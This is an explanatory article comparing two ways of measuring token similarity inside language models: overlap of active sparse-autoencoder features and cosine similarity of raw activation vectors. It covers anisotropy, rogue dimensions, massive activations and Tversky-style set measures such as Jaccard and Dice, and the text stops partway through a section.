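# Comparing tokens by shared sparse-autoencoder features and by raw activations

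## What is being compared when two tokens are called similar inside a model?

A large language model first divides text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word but sometimes only part of one. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) gives the example of "corkscrew", which Meta's Llama 3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and updates it at every layer. When researchers call two tokens similar inside a model, they mean that two of these vectors score high on some measure of similarity.

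There are two main ways to take that measurement. The older one compares the lists directly, usually by the angle between them. The newer one converts each list into a small set of learned features, then counts the features the two sets share.

The lists are long. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 2 family: the smallest model has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, the largest 46 layers and vectors of 4,608. Both are transformers, as are most current language models, and a transformer builds its vectors by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

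h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The model looks up the starting vector h(0) in a table that stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In each layer, the attention step (Attn) adds information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately and adds its result. The vector at any layer is therefore the stored vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most comparisons of tokens take their activation vectors from it.

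A transformer gives the same word different vectors in different places because attention brings in the surrounding text. Older methods such as word2vec had one vector per word. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) uses a simplified formula to describe that vector as an average over the word's senses, weighted by how common each sense is. *ICA Lens* (2026) follows four occurrences of "bank" in a short paragraph, two of them financial and two at the edge of a river. All four start from the same stored vector, and the financial and river uses then move apart. In later layers, one of the river uses breaks down into components for water, posture, movement and outdoor space, because the words before it set a physical scene.

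In models of this kind, a token's vector can depend only on the token itself and the text before it. In the phrase "a bank of earth", the vector for "bank" can't reflect the words "of earth", which settle its meaning. For this reason alone, two tokens that a human reader would easily match may have quite different vectors.

### Why researchers compare tokens

One use of comparing tokens is to find out which inputs a model treats alike, and whether people would group them the same way. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the similarities among vectors for words such as "hawk" and "penguin", taken from classic psychology experiments, reproduce human categories such as "bird". *From Associations to Activations* (2026) computes a table of word similarities at every layer and compares the geometry of the vectors with the models' behaviour.

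Researchers can also use comparison to search. They start with one interesting example, find its nearest neighbours and see what they have in common. Bolik and colleagues did this with 30,000 snippets from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and one neighbourhood consisted largely of passages about political conferences and summits.

Another question is whether a model gives two wordings of the same thing the same representation. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a paraphrase of each. If the model's vectors track meaning, they should stay close when only the script or the phrasing changes.

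A sentence has many tokens and therefore many vectors, so a study like Karne's has to choose one vector to represent the whole sentence. Karne uses the vector at the final token, where attention can bring in information from all the earlier tokens. The same measures still apply because this is a comparison of two vectors. Words that span several tokens raise a similar problem. Bolik and colleagues average the raw vectors over a word's tokens, but for the feature comparison they pool every feature that fires on any of those tokens, so the two measures don't start from quite the same representation of the word.

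### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

The 2,304 numbers need not each stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, a single coordinate of an inner layer, that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in small artificial networks. A layer with n dimensions can store many more than n concepts if each concept has its own direction, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few concepts are present at any moment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws the smallest useful case, five concepts in a plane with directions 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are added together, measuring the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second contributes 0.31 of interference.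 That is a serious error, but high-dimensional space has far more room. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and coordinates that are hard to interpret do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two concepts are stored along perpendicular directions and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45°. Every neuron then responds to both concepts, although the directions do not overlap and the rotation can be reversed without losing information. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one coordinate. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, researchers looking for a concept have to find its direction.

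### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the language model, that researchers train on a large set of the model's activation vectors. It takes in an activation vector x and learns to output an approximation x̂. Only a few of its hidden units, called features, may be active at once, so the SAE has to describe each vector with a few features from a large dictionary.

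The encoder comes first. It multiplies x by a matrix E, which has one row per feature, and adds a bias:

a = Ex + b

Each entry of a is a score for one feature. An activation function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, and what remains is the code:

z = σ(a)

Three versions of σ are common. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores. JumpReLU keeps a score only when it exceeds a positive threshold learned separately for each feature.

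The decoder turns the code back into an activation vector. Every feature i has a decoder direction dᵢ, usually of length one, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The pentagon shows what the activation function is for. Suppose the encoder's rows are the five directions, with no bias, and the input vector contains only the first concept. The scores are 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU leaves three features active, although only one concept is present. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours but also reduce the correct value from 1 to 0.69. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first feature and leaves its value at 1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first feature and one of its neighbours. So the list of active features depends on the design of the SAE, even when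 the feature directions are the same.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce a loss with two terms, here in the early form that goes with ReLU:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the squared length of the part of the activation vector that the sum of features leaves out. The second term penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally it would penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and gives ordinary training no slope to follow, so the penalty uses the sum of their values instead. A known side effect is that this pushes all values down, even those of features that are clearly present. Decoder directions have length one because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its values and lengthening its directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser.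 *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's open SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU and penalises the number of active features itself, with an approximate slope for the thresholds. TopK needs no penalty, since k already fixes the number of active features.

This loss doesn't refer to meaning. The labels come later, when a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. They report that weaker activations are commonly less specific in this way, which matters when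 counting features because a simple count treats weak and strong activations the same.

### How many features a token has

The features with a value above zero form the token's active set:

A(x) = {i : zᵢ > 0}

The average size of this set over many tokens is the SAE's L0, and the total number of features is its dictionary width. McDougall and colleagues offer widths from about 16,000 to about a million, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. Karne uses the narrow, sparse end of that range, with a width of 16,384 and an L0 between 10 and 20. The targets are approximate, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports L0 values of 20.2, 21.5 and 23.6 for such SAEs at three layers of Gemma 3's one-billion-parameter model. In this setting, about 20 of the 16,384 features are active on an average token, or roughly one in 800.

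Templeton and colleagues trained larger SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The total number of features can overstate how many an SAE uses. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

One test of how well about 20 features describe a token's vector is to replace the vector with the SAE's reconstruction, let the language model carry on, and measure how much of its predictive performance survives. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports 93.9% for a JumpReLU SAE with a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 19, rising to 97.4% at an L0 of 68. However, a model can predict well from a reconstruction that is still some distance from the original vector. Templeton and colleagues claim only that their SAEs account for at least 65%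 of the variance in the activation vectors, so the raw vector may contain a good deal that the feature list lacks.

The figure of 20 active features is a setting of the SAE, not a fact about tokens, and researchers disagree about the right value. Google generally recommends SAEs with an L0 (the average number of active features per token) of 30 to 60 and a width of 64k or 256k on its download page *gemma scope 2 4b it*. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) estimates that one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model needs an L0 of 200 to 250, and finds that most open SAEs have an L0 below 100. If that estimate is right, many published sets of active features are too small.

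### A number or a list

Suppose two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the usual measure of the angle between their vectors. This number is calculated from every coordinate and doesn't show why the vectors are similar. They could share a topic, a part of speech, or merely something common to nearly all vectors in that layer. Now suppose each token has 20 active features and they share eight. Someone can read the labels of those eight and see that five concern money and three concern grammar. They can also read the labels of the twelve features each token has that the other lacks. For this reason, Bolik and colleagues tried overlap between active sets as "a more interpretable similarity measure".

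A readable list of shared features is useful only if it is accurate. A feature's label may fit its strongest examples but not the token being compared, and the SAE may leave out something that the activation vector contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent, since a dictionary can spread one concept over several features or let a specialised feature carry a broader one. They also distinguish between whether an SAE has recovered the structure that is really there and whether people can understand what it has recovered. An overlap score can therefore be easy to interpret but still measure similarity wrongly, because the SAE has not recovered that structure.

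## What does cosine similarity of raw activations measure?

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For activation vectors x and y with n coordinates each, it is

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

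Cosine similarity is a sum of one contribution per coordinate, where coordinate i contributes xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). Take x = (100, 1, 0) and y = (100, 0, 1). Their dot product is 10,000 and each has length √10,001, so their cosine is 0.9999, all of it from the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. If the first coordinate is 100 for every token in the layer, the 0.9999 carries no information specific to these two tokens. Real activation vectors are often similar to this example.

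### Why unrelated tokens get high scores

If activation vectors pointed in all directions equally, two tokens picked at random would have an average cosine of about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this crowding of vectors into a narrow cone anisotropy. Because of it, other cosine scores should be compared with the average for random pairs. If that average is 0.99, two uses of the same word that score 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair.

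A shared offset is enough to produce such numbers. Suppose each vector is a common vector c plus an individual part, and the individual parts are perpendicular to c and to one another, each r times as long as c. The dot product of two such vectors is ‖c‖² and the squared length of each is (1 + r²)‖c‖², so

cos = 1 / (1 + r²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) supplies values for r. It measures how far each vocabulary item's average vector lies from the overall average, as a fraction of the overall average's length. In GPT-2 this fraction is around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. The formula gives cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.92 for these values, close to what Ethayarajh found. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2 the fraction is 0.6 to 0.7, which gives about 0.7. Individual tokens vary more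 than these averages, so the cosine similarity between real tokens should be somewhat lower.

Newer models are no less anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 open models at the layers where each mixed languages most. The average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B both at 0.99. These two families were also the best at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages, so anisotropy doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad, though it causes problems when people use cosines to measure the model. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

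### A few coordinates can decide the score

The offset can be concentrated in a few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosines of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia by coordinate, as in the example above. In the later layers of the four transformers they tested, between one and five of the 768 coordinates dominated the cosines. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions. They found no dominant coordinate in word2vec or in GloVe, a similar older method.

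A rogue dimension whose value is large and nearly constant raises all cosine scores together and leaves the order of the pairs mostly intact. If the large value varies from token to token, it also determines which pairs score as similar. To separate the two effects, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate, recomputed every cosine and measured how much of the variance in the original scores the new scores explained.

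| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | Variance in scores still explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |
| Word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |

Of the four transformers, BERT has the lowest average similarity between random pairs, yet its similarities depend almost entirely on one coordinate. A low average therefore doesn't prove that the measure reflects many coordinates. GPT-2's similarities also depend heavily on a few coordinates. Removing its top three instead of only the top one lowers its figure in the last column from 82% to 23%.

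These coordinates tended to vary with punctuation and position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the start of their texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case. It calls a single coordinate of a token's vector a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations in that model appeared in two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. Mixtral-8x7B also had them on words such as "and" and "of". *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the phenomenon pervasive and traces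 it to one channel in the input to one feed-forward network. Once that channel's value passes a certain point, the network's output becomes massive.

The massive activation of 2,622 adds about 6.9 million to the token's squared length. The token's roughly 4,000 ordinary coordinates would add only about 5,000 in total even if each were as large as 1.1, a value that only the top 1% reach. Two tokens that both have the massive activation therefore have a cosine close to 1, whatever the texts are about. If only one of them has it, the cosine mostly reflects how much of the other token's length lies in the massive coordinates. Massive activations don't affect the cosine between two ordinary tokens, so if that cosine is too high, the cause is a shared offset or a rogue dimension. In two LLaMA2 models, Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the coordinates with massive activations and those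 that are large across many tokens.

This matters when choosing a token to represent a sentence. The final token, which Karne's study uses, is often a full stop, and in some models a full stop can carry a massive activation.

The model may still depend on these coordinates. When Sun and colleagues set just four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their average values instead left accuracy unchanged, so the model depends on them as constants. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the dominant coordinates in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the predictions. In both cases, a coordinate's size determines its weight in a cosine but doesn't show how much it distinguishes one token's content from another's.

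### Repairs

The mildest repair leaves the vectors alone and rescales the score. If b is the average cosine of random pairs in that layer, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* divides by 1 − b, so that a random pair scores 0 and an identical pair 1:

adjusted score = (cos − b) / (1 − b)

This makes scores from different layers or models easier to compare. It can't change which pairs in a layer rank highest, so it can't correct a ranking distorted by a rogue dimension.

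Centring, which subtracts the layer's mean vector from every token's vector, removes a shared offset. In the three-coordinate example, it works perfectly if the first coordinate is always 100. Suppose instead that the first coordinate averages 80 and is 100 in x and 60 in y, while the other two coordinates average zero. The cosine is 0.9998 before centring. Centring changes the vectors to (20, 1, 0) and (−20, 0, 1), and the cosine becomes −0.998. The first coordinate still controls the score, but it now makes the vectors nearly opposite in direction. Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same limit in real models. They scored each repair by how well the resulting cosines matched human ratings of word similarity, and centring helped considerably except in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most.

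Centring sometimes makes little difference because the offset has little effect on the result. Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine come from other languages. Centring changed their 0-to-1 index by only 0.003 on average, even though random pairs had cosines of up to 0.99. When *From Associations to Activations* predicted similarity in models' behaviour from cosines between their activation vectors, centring raised the variance explained at the best layer from 0.665 to 0.691. A neighbour search or a regression can still work with an offset that would make a fixed threshold, such as "count every pair above 0.9 as similar", useless.

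The mean also has to exclude tokens with extremely long activation vectors, because even one can distort it. If the first token's vector in a 1,000-token text were 1,000 times as long as the others, it would contribute a vector as long as an ordinary token's to the mean. If the ordinary tokens' vectors were perpendicular to it and to one another, subtracting that mean would raise the cosine between every pair of them from 0 to about 0.5. Leaving the first position out of the mean avoids this in models whose massive activations occur there.

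Standardising goes one step further than centring. It also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ, the typical size of its variation across tokens:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

where mᵢ is the coordinate's mean. If σ is 20 for the first coordinate and 1 for the other two, the vectors in the example become (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), with a cosine of −0.5. The first coordinate now counts no more than the others. This was the most successful repair in the comparison with human ratings, improving on the original vectors everywhere except BERT's early layers. Standardised late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers did, or better. Earlier researchers had concluded that the late layers lose word meaning, but the meaning was still there, and the rogue dimensions had hidden it.

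Standardising makes sense only if the coordinates are meaningful units, because rotating the space changes standardised cosines but leaves ordinary ones unchanged. Some coordinates do stand out in trained models, although the residual stream has no preferred axes by design, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the reason is itself a research question. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that GPT-2's massive activations are confined to coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Standardising suits such problems, but it also enlarges coordinates that barely vary and may contain mostly noise.

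Another option is to remove the leading principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. This doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it does require that the leading directions contain no information the researcher wants. Holmström and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models. At many layers, two components held 98% of the variance, but a simple classifier couldn't identify a text's language from them. It identified the language with 96% to 99% accuracy when given everything outside those two components.

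Massive activations explain part of this pattern. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one very long vector forces a dominant direction on the whole set. If its squared length is c times the sum of all the others' squared lengths, the leading direction holds at least c / (c + 1) of the total squared length. If the first token is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, c is about 1,000, so the leading direction holds at least 99.9% of the total and describes almost only that token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which is mainly about the problems this causes in SAE training, reports that the effect of leaving out the first position varies by model. The leading component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

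The number of components to remove has to be found by trial and error. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which generally helped, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one worked better in RoBERTa, but no number worked well in GPT-2's final layer.

The last repair is rank correlation, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, from smallest to largest, and correlates the ranks. A value of 2,622 then counts only as the top rank. This method needs no statistics from other tokens, and it improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. However, it ignores how far apart two values are, and like standardising, it depends on the choice of axes.

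The human ratings are a limited test of all these repairs. People judged words without context, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences before comparing them. A repair that works for averages may help less when comparing two individual tokens, because that comparison depends heavily on context.

### What the raw vector has in its favour

Despite these faults, cosine has advantages over a comparison through an SAE. It needs no trained dictionary, so nobody has to choose a width or sparsity level, and two researchers with the same model and text will get the same number. It also uses the whole activation vector, including the part that an SAE leaves out, although it weights that part by its size. For example, the language information that Holmström and colleagues found outside the two main components was present in the vectors but could have had very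 little influence on a cosine.

Cosine also varies smoothly. If a vector changes by 1% of its length, its direction turns by at most about 0.6 degrees, and its cosine with any other vector changes by no more than 0.01. A count of active features can jump, because a tiny change can push a feature's score over its threshold.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask when cosine reflects distance between the values of a concept that comes in degrees, such as dates or colours. Their central assumption is that for nearby values, the cosine between the vectors representing them is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos. When d is small, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about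 √(−2g′(0)) · d. Small steps through the concept therefore correspond to proportional steps between vectors, and adding them up shows that the length of a path along the curve of vectors is proportional to the length of the path through the concept.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. Distances along the curve did not match calendar distances, because recent years were spaced further apart. The correlation was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, but they chose that scale after the calendar scale had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it beforehand. For days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97, although cosine similarity stopped tracking distance for days that were far apart.

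This is a good argument for using cosine within one concept, but a weaker one for comparing whole activation vectors, because the test on years first used an SAE to isolate the relevant part of each vector, and the test on days kept only a few leading components. A whole activation vector mixes many concepts, so the cosine between two of them combines the distances within each concept.

### Is the ordinary dot product the right one?

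All the repairs so far keep the assumption that, once the vectors are cleaned up, the ordinary dot product is the right way to compare them. There are many alternatives. Any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length defines its own cosine:

cos_M(x, y) = xᵀMy / √(xᵀMx · yᵀMy)

When M is the identity matrix, this is the usual cosine similarity formula. For centred vectors, a diagonal M with entries 1/σᵢ² gives the standardised version. *Comparing in context* (2022) argues for changing M rather than the vectors, and treats the usual choice of M as an assumption that needs defending.

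The cosine similarity of two activations can change without any change in what the model computes. This is easiest to see when the model's next step is linear, so that a weight matrix W turns the activation vector h into Wh. If A is any invertible matrix, replacing h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹ gives the same output, since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, but it can change the cosines. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of three turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Dividing the weights applied to that coordinate by three keeps the model's output the same.

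A real transformer has less freedom than this. It normalises each vector before using it, usually by dividing by a multiple of the vector's ordinary length, so stretching one coordinate affects all the others. This makes the ordinary dot product a somewhat natural choice. But the model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the attention heads and MLPs that follow each apply their own weights. Two vectors may be similar after one component's weights are applied and quite different after another's. The best choice of M depends on which later computation the researcher cares about, and there may be no single M that suits them all.

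### Reading a score of 0.8

Activations in the smallest Gemma 2 model have 2,304 coordinates. If they pointed in random directions, their cosines would cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and a cosine of 0.8 would be overwhelming evidence of similarity. In the actual layer, 0.8 may not be evidence of similarity, because random pairs of tokens may also have a high average cosine. If random pairs average 0.6, the rescaled score is 0.5. If they average 0.9, the score is −1, and the two tokens are less alike than a typical random pair.

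The score should first be reported with the average for random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second diagnostic, the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. When all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio equals the random-pair average. If the two differ, the vectors' lengths vary a lot, possibly because a few are very long. Another useful check is whether the score stays similar after the largest coordinates are removed, since BERT's modest random-pair average did not reveal how much its scores depended on them.

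Comparisons also need to control for word frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) fitted a regression to 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower, after controlling for the number of senses and other differences. At that rate, the cosine between two uses of a word would be about 0.1 lower if the word were 1,000 times as common. A cosine of 0.8 for a very common word may therefore mean the same as 0.9 for a rare one.

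After those checks, a researcher can say that one pair is closer than most other pairs in the same layer of the same model. Chaining such statements is risky, because if A and B score 0.8 and B and C score 0.8, A and C can score anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

Even then, two pairs of tokens can have a cosine of 0.8 for different reasons. If two tokens share a component of strength 2 for money, and each also has a component of strength 1 that the other lacks, their cosine is 0.8, provided the three directions are at right angles to each other. The cosine is also 0.8 if the shared component is for the past tense instead.

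## How is the overlap between two tokens' active features measured?

Tokens that are similar because both concern money should share a feature for money, and tokens that are similar because both are in the past tense should share a feature for tense. A researcher can use an SAE to list the features two tokens share. To turn that list into a similarity score, the researcher also has to decide how much each shared feature adds and how much each unshared feature subtracts. Psychologists worked on that question decades before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

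### Tversky's case against distance

Most theories of similarity in psychology treated objects as points in a space, with similar objects close together. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned three properties of every distance measure: each object is at distance zero from itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

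People's similarity judgements were not symmetric. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Tversky also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed for one group. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. He argued against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

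His alternative describes each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, then A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B the features that only a has, and B − A the features that only b has. Tversky's contrast model scores the pair as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how much a set of features matters, in the simplest case by counting them, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. If α is greater than β, features that only a has lower the score more than features that only b has. Students presumably had more features in mind for China than for North Korea. Comparing North Korea to China therefore left fewer of the heavily weighted features unmatched than comparing China to North Korea.

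A related formula, the ratio model, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Researchers now usually call it the Tversky index:

S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A)]

How a measure treats unshared features matters a lot when objects have many features. In another experiment, 67% of one group of students judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanys more different from each other than Ceylon and Nepal. The students knew the Germanys better, so that pair had more shared features and more unshared ones. The same problem arises for tokens with large active sets, which can share more features than another pair and also differ in more.

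Tversky's model describes human judgement, which a language model's representations need not follow. It also requires a list of features, which an SAE supplies. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of his model, argues that people identify features by judging what is similar, so nobody can fix the list in advance or independently of context. An SAE does fix its dictionary before anyone compares two tokens, but it learned its features by training to reconstruct activation vectors, so the geometry of those vectors has already influenced which features it learned.

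### Counting shared features

Let A and B now be the active sets of two tokens, and let f count features. Several familiar measures are then special cases of the Tversky index. Setting α and β to 1 gives Jaccard overlap, since the denominator becomes the number of features active in at least one token:

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Setting both to ½ gives the Dice coefficient, which divides the number of shared features by the average size of the two sets:

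Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives one-sided containment, the fraction of A's features that B also has:

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller set instead. It equals the larger of the two containments, so no fixed choice of α and β produces it:

overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Suppose token A has four active features, with values f1 = 6, f2 = 1, f3 = 1 and f4 = 2. Token B also has four, with f1 = 5, f2 = 1, f5 = 2 and f6 = 1. Two of the six distinct features are active in both tokens, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. Containment, the overlap coefficient and Dice all give 0.5, because both sets have four members. These three measures differ when A is compared with a third token, C, which has only f1 and f2 active. The containment of C in A is 1 and the containment of A in C is 0.5, the kind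 of asymmetry Tversky wanted. The overlap coefficient for A and C is 1, Dice is 0.67 and Jaccard is 0.5.

Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap. But only the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, satisfies the triangle inequality for any three sets, meaning that the direct distance between two sets is never greater than the total distance through a third. If Jamaica's only feature is "Caribbean", Russia's is "communist" and Cuba has both, the Dice distances (1 minus the coefficient) are 0.33 from Jamaica to Cuba, 0.33 from Cuba to Russia and 1 from Jamaica to Russia. The total distance through Cuba is less than the direct distance, which violates the inequality. The Jaccard distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which just satisfy it. Jaccard is also symmetric and gives every token an overlap of 1 with itself, so it has all three properties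 that Tversky questioned, even though it compares features.

None of these formulas counts features that are inactive in both tokens. The simple matching coefficient does, and *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists it among measures for finding features that fire together. The paper compares pairs of features by the blocks of text that activate both, but the same formulas work for pairs of tokens. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 16,378 are inactive in both token A and token B. Counting these as matches, along with the active features the tokens share, gives a coefficient of 0.9998. Two tokens with 20 active features each and none in common would still score 0.998. Because most features in a sparse code are inactive in both tokens of any pair, counting them does little to distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

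The phi coefficient, also on their list, uses the inactive features in a better way. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones. For a dictionary of width m it equals

φ = (m|A ∩ B| − |A||B|) / √(|A||B|(m − |A|)(m − |B|))

The subtraction removes the overlap expected by chance, so φ averages 0 for random sets. For tokens A and B, φ is 0.50, almost the same as Dice, because the chance overlap between two sets of four features is tiny in a dictionary of this size.

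### Counting strength and rarity

A plain count gives a feature with a value of 0.1 the same weight as one with a value of 10. To include strength, weighted Jaccard replaces the sizes of the sets with sums of feature values. With z for the first token's code and z′ for the second's, it is

weighted Jaccard = Σᵢ min(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / Σᵢ max(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)

When every value is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Jaccard. In the example, the smaller values add up to 5 + 1 = 6 and the larger ones to 6 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 13, so the score is 6/13, or about 0.46.

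Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) faced the same choices in *Tversky Neural Networks*, where they built Tversky's measure into the layers of a neural network. An object's set contains every feature whose direction has a positive dot product with the object's vector, which resembles a ReLU encoder without a bias. To measure shared features, they tried the smaller of the two values, their product and several other combinations. For unshared features, they tried counting only those the other object lacks entirely, and also counting the surplus when both objects have a feature but one has more of it. In the example, counting only f3 to f6 as differences gives 6 / 12 = 0.5. Adding the surplus of 1 in f1 gives 6 / 13, which is weighted Jaccard. Products and surpluses worked best when they trained a layer to learn a small logical function, but this isn't evidence about which score best describes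 an already trained network.

Another option is to take the cosine similarity of the two codes:

code cosine = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

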